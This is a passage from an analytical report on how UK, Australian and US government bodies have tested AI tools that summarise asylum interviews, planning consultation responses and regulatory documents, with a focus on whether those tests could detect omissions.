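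The passes and failures add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. The second review may explain some of these. Any summary that fails or that somebody flags goes to it, and 56 did. If those included all 45 failures, the other 11 were flagged without failing, and the Home Office may have counted them separately from the passes. Eight would still be missing, perhaps because the experts hadn't finished marking them.

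The failure rate in the first review depends on how the 19 missing verdicts are counted. The usual figure of 22% (45 of 203) is correct only if none of them were failures, so it is the lowest rate consistent with the published numbers. Leaving the 19 out raises the rate to 24% (45 of 184). If all 19 were failures, the rate would be 32% (64 of 203).

Of the 56 summaries in the second review, 30 failed again. In Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the campaigners divide the 30 by the original 203 to get a second failure rate of 15%. That is right only if all 56 came from the 203, and some may not have, because caseworkers can also report bad summaries.

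Illingworth stresses that more than half failed twice, but the second review also reversed many of the first verdicts. If all 45 failures were among the 56, the second reviewers overturned at least 15 of them, or a third. Either the first reviewers were too strict or the second were too lenient. A summary that the first reviewer wrongly passed doesn't get a second review unless somebody flags it, so those mistakes can go uncorrected.

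### An omission can't fail a summary by itself

The experts mark each summary on five criteria, but only two can make it fail. A summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency with the interview. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, doesn't make it fail.

Suppose an applicant says that police detained him twice and beat him the second time because he belonged to an opposition party. The summary gives both detentions with the right dates but omits the beating and the reason for it. Everything in the summary is true, so it should score well for consistency, and a caseworker might still find it a useful introduction to the case. It could pass even with the lowest possible score for relevance. An expert could fail it as "not useful", but the published rule doesn't require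 that, and two experts could easily disagree.

Consistency is close to what was called faithfulness for the basin file, and relevance is close to coverage. The 22% therefore mostly measures failures of faithfulness and general usefulness, and the share of summaries with a serious omission could be higher or lower. The Home Office should already have relevance scores for most of the 203 summaries. It could publish how many of the 139 that passed had a low relevance score, and applicants would learn more about omissions from that than from anything it has released so far.

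The different rules also make it hard to compare the live results with the pilot. Open Rights Group points out that the error rate has risen since the pilot. Specialists in the pilot could remove a summary for missing information, which is not a ground for failure now, so on that count the rise would understate any decline in quality. But a summary can now fail for being unhelpful even if it is accurate and complete, so the tool may not have got worse at all. Specialists no longer screen every summary, however, so most summaries that would fail the test now reach caseworkers.

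### Was a sample of 203 too small?

Open Rights Group could only estimate that 0.3% of the summaries were checked, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many the tool has written. Illingworth shows how to calculate it. The Home Office handles an average of 17,515 asylum cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months, and the 203 summaries checked are 0.29% of that.

But the tool ran for only four days in April. The same monthly average gives about 55,000 cases from 27 April to the end of July, which raises the share to 0.37%. The share would be higher still if some of those cases had no new summary. That seems likely, because a case can take many months and the tool summarises only interviews.

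Whether the share is 0.3% or 1% makes little difference to the precision of the failure rate. A random sample of 203 is large enough to show that failures are common, but too small to show whether they are more common for particular groups of applicants. If one applicant in 20 gave the interview in a certain language, the sample would include only about ten of them. Even if all ten summaries passed, the failure rate for that language could be as high as 26%. It is also unclear whether the Home Office chose the 203 at random, and if it didn't, the confidence interval means little.

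The criticism is stronger if the checks are supposed to protect individual applicants. If the tool wrote only 10,000 summaries, far fewer than the estimates above, a 22% failure rate would mean about 2,200 were faulty. The experts found 45. Caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox, but Illingworth found that it received only seven reports in four months. Either caseworkers rarely notice faults or they rarely report them, so the regulator of any similar tool shouldn't treat a lack of reports as a sign of quality.

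### What ministers say

Before the rollout, an MP asked about the error rates of AI tools in asylum casework, and Norris (2026), also in *Asylum*, repeated the pilot's figure of 9%. Another question, four days later, was how the Home Office would keep summaries with missing information from reaching caseworkers. Norris answered that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He mentioned an inbox and expert testing for the department's other AI tool, and said that the same approach for summaries was "being set out". Specialists stopped faulty summaries in the pilot, but he didn't describe any step that would do the same.

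If caseworkers read the whole transcript, an omission from the summary should rarely matter. The main evidence that they might not is that caseworkers with a summary in the pilot reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

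That argument is strong but not conclusive. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and one who had already read the full transcript might need less time to go back over it weeks later. The times were also self-reported. Separate timings for the first reading and later rereading would show which explanation is right, and the Home Office could collect them without new technology.

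The routine quality checks do not cover the summary itself. According to Illingworth, ministers pointed to a monthly check on whether caseworkers read all the evidence. A reviewer could pass a caseworker on that check without comparing the summary with the transcript.

The department's second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions from official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. In its pilot in late 2024, users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. But users who hadn't opened the notes couldn't know whether an answer that seemed sufficient had left out a paragraph about, say, the treatment of a particular minority. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full note, just as they are supposed to read the full transcript. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that expert testing of this tool was continuing. Electronic Immigration Network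 reported that his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed the testing had stopped by August.

More evidence may be coming. Before the rollout, the government said its analysts planned follow-up evaluations of the summary tool "in due course", according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. In October 2026 a spokesperson said the Home Office monitored both tools and had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for information as it chooses its topics for next year, but it hasn't confirmed an inspection. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit, saying the tools are still at an early stage.

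Open Rights Group identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, while Bot Mutiny describes it as GPT-4, which OpenAI says it will retire in January 2027. If that includes the version the Home Office uses, the department will have to switch models. The 9% and 22% figures will not apply to the new model, so any new evaluation may have to start from scratch.

A separate case involved an apparent fabrication, which is easier to expose than an omission. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. It isn't known whether either tool was involved.

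### PlanAI and the officers' summaries

The Greater Cambridge planners had a better opportunity to measure omissions, because officers and PlanAI each summarised every comment for three consultations in January 2025. According to Green and colleagues, the planning service compared the two sets and found no noticeable difference in quality. Where the summaries differed, either the wording had changed without affecting the meaning or the AI had included something the officer hadn't.

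This account includes no case in which the AI left out a point that the officer had recorded, but the service's own evaluation document contains one, the complaint about a hospital that appears in the officer's summary but not in the AI's. Green and colleagues don't report how many summaries were compared, what counted as a missing point, or the error rate, so readers can't tell whether the hospital complaint was a rare exception. They call the comparison independent. The planning service carried it out separately from the university team, but the service had also advised on the tool's design, and two of its staff are among the five co-authors.

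The comparison also can't reveal points that both the officer and the AI left out. To find those, someone would have to list the points in each original comment before looking at either summary. This wouldn't take long for short comments. At five minutes each, 300 would take 25 hours.

The developers ran the tool on 100,385 comments on 164 planning documents from 2012 to 2024 and compared its output with what officers had published. They used the results as "qualitative insights" for improving the tool but didn't report how many of the officers' points it conveyed.

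None of this can support the claim that the tool's design makes it "not possible" to miss key points, and even a perfect result wouldn't. If the planners had checked 300 random summaries and found no omissions, up to 1% of summaries could still have one. The latest draft plan drew more than 8,400 comments, so 1% would be about 84 summaries.

PlanAI saved time, but less than MHCLG's description suggests. MHCLG says the time taken to analyse the responses fell from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, but the 18.5 hours covered only summarising, and the whole job took 65 hours. If PlanAI had done all of the summarising and nobody had checked its work, the total would have fallen by 28%.

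### The five-council pilot

In 2026, Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region Combined Authority tried PlanAI on their own consultations. MHCLG reports efficiency gains of around 90%, but does not state which tasks this covers. Some authorities spent two to three weeks redacting responses, formatting data and rerunning the tool before they had usable results. Practice should reduce some of that time, but authorities will at least still have to redact responses for every consultation.

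The ministry published no omission rate for any of the five. The closest is Greenwich's finding that the tool had tagged some comments with the wrong policy. A wrong tag can cause an omission even if every comment is summarized perfectly. Suppose a resident's comment on a policy about tall buildings contains the only warning that a site floods, and the tool tags it as a comment on design. The officer revising the flooding policy would get a report without the warning, and a check that compared each comment with its own summary would not catch the error.

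Greenwich received 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, so its planners could have measured how often the AI tool failed to send a comment to the right policy. Two officers could have tagged a random 200 comments without seeing the AI's tags, settled their differences, and counted the tool's errors. The result would have helped the other authorities more than the sensible but general advice to use clear policy names.

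MHCLG is more cautious about quality than the developers were. It describes the output as a good first draft that officers still need to check, and notes that some thematic reports needed several rounds of adjustment. But it also calls the output "an impartial account of all responses". The pilot had no published test that could show this, because an account that omitted some people's points would look equally impartial.

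### Tools that sort responses by theme

Plymouth, South Hams and West Devon tested a different product, made by Commonplace, which tags consultation responses by theme, place and sentiment. *Plymouth, South Hams and West Devon improve analysis with AI*, a government case study from December 2025, reports that processing became 66% faster, saving up to ten minutes per response. More than 1,400 residents took part. The councils concluded that officers must still oversee the results. The case study includes no accuracy figure or test for omissions.

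It also involved much easier material than a regulatory filing. The councils designed the survey around quick polls and short written answers, and they plan to test AI summaries on longer technical responses later. Models did better after training on local data, which is useful for other councils to know, but training on past tags would also teach a model to miss whatever past officers missed.

The UK government's own tool, Consult, finds themes in consultation responses and assigns each response to them. In its first live use, in 2025, it analysed over 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials analysed the same responses, and the government reported that their results were nearly identical to Consult's.

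Agreement of this kind is good evidence that a tool can find the main themes, which is most of what a policy team wants from a large public consultation, but it is weak evidence that the tool can catch rare points. Suppose a regulator used a similar tool on the basin file's 3,000 form letters about jobs and the hydrogeologist's letter about hard frost. If the tool put the hydrogeologist's letter under "general concerns", it would still agree with officers on 3,000 of the 3,001 letters, or 99.97%, and the order of the themes wouldn't change. To test for omissions, evaluators would have to start from the unusual responses and check how the tool handled each one.

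### An early blind comparison in Australia

One of the best-designed government tests is also one of the most out of date. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, had Amazon Web Services test whether Llama 2, an open model from Meta, could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. ASIC staff summarised the same five submissions, and assessors scored both sets of summaries without being told that AI had written one of them.

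The staff summaries scored 81% and the AI summaries 47%. The assessors marked each summary on its coherence, its length, and how well it identified mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to regulation. A summary would therefore lose marks for leaving out a recommendation, which is not the case in most later evaluations. The assessors also said the AI summaries missed nuance and context, and thought checking them could create extra work.

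The scores aren't coverage rates, because they include style, and five submissions are too few to estimate how often any model omits something. Llama 2 was already well behind the best models in 2024, so the result shouldn't count against a tool in use today. The design is still worth copying, because ASIC decided what the summaries had to contain before anyone marked them, and hiding who or what wrote each one kept the assessors from marking the machine's summaries more harshly or leniently. A regulator could repeat the test with a current model, a few dozen filings and a separate score for missing facts.

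### Elsa and American environmental reviews

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language model tool, for tasks that included summarising reports of side effects. The following month CNN reported that current and former employees had seen it invent studies and misrepresent real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models can. The FDA commissioner said he hadn't heard those particular concerns and that staff didn't have to use the tool. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department said the information in the report was mischaracterised and taken out of context.

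The employees' examples show that Elsa sometimes fabricated studies in its first weeks, but neither the employees nor the officials said how often, and the official reply didn't include a test that would answer the examples. Most of the complaints were about fabrications, but this isn't evidence that omissions were rarer, because omissions are harder to notice.

Elsa has since reached version 4.0, which can access far more of the agency's data and read scanned pages. Both changes could reduce omissions, since a summary can't include a document that the tool can't open. They also make the 2025 reports a poor guide to the current version. The FDA doesn't appear to have published an omission test for any version. Its reviewers write detailed assessments of each application, so it could test Elsa by giving it the files of past applications and checking whether the summaries include every safety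 concern the reviewers raised.

American environmental agencies have somewhat more public research to draw on. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which runs PermitAI, built a set of questions and answers from environmental impact statements and used it to compare language models. The models generally answered better when given retrieved passages than when given a whole document. This tested lookup, since each question pointed to an answer known to be in the text. It can show whether a model would find the chloride limit when asked, but not whether it would mention the reading in a general summary.

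No agency seems to have published an equivalent test for summaries of impact statements or of the comments on them. The material for one exists, because final impact statements have long included the agency's responses to substantive comments. Researchers could have a tool summarize the original comments from an old case, then count how many of the issues the agency answered appear in the summary. This test would also miss issues that the agency overlooked, but some of those later came up in court, and researchers could add them from the judgments.

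### The designs compared

The table covers the published evaluations of each tool. The last column shows whether an omission could have affected the result, not whether evaluators found any.

| Evaluation | Method | Size | What counted against the tool | Could it detect omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office pilot, 2024 | Specialists reviewed every summary before use | 334 cases logged by the test groups | Inaccurate or missing information | Yes, but with no separate figure |
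| Home Office live checks, 2026 | Experts marked a sample of summaries | 203 summaries | Low consistency, or not useful for getting to know the case | Only indirectly, because a low relevance score can't fail a summary |
| PlanAI, 2025 | Officers summarised the same comments | Three consultations | No published rule | Only points that the officer had recorded |
| PlanAI, 2026 | Planning authorities reported their experience | Five authorities | No published rule | Only if an officer happened to notice |
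| Commonplace | Councils measured processing time | Over 1,400 participants | Slow processing | No |
| Consult, 2025 | Officials analysed the same responses | Over 2,000 responses | Different themes from the officials' | Common themes, but probably not rare points |
| ASIC, 2024 | Assessors scored AI and staff summaries blind | Five submissions | Low marks on set criteria, including missed recommendations | Yes, for the content that ASIC specified |
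| Elsa | No published test of summaries | None | Not applicable | No |
| PermitAI question set | Researchers compared models' answers with known ones | Questions from impact statements | Wrong answers | No, because each question points to the missing fact |
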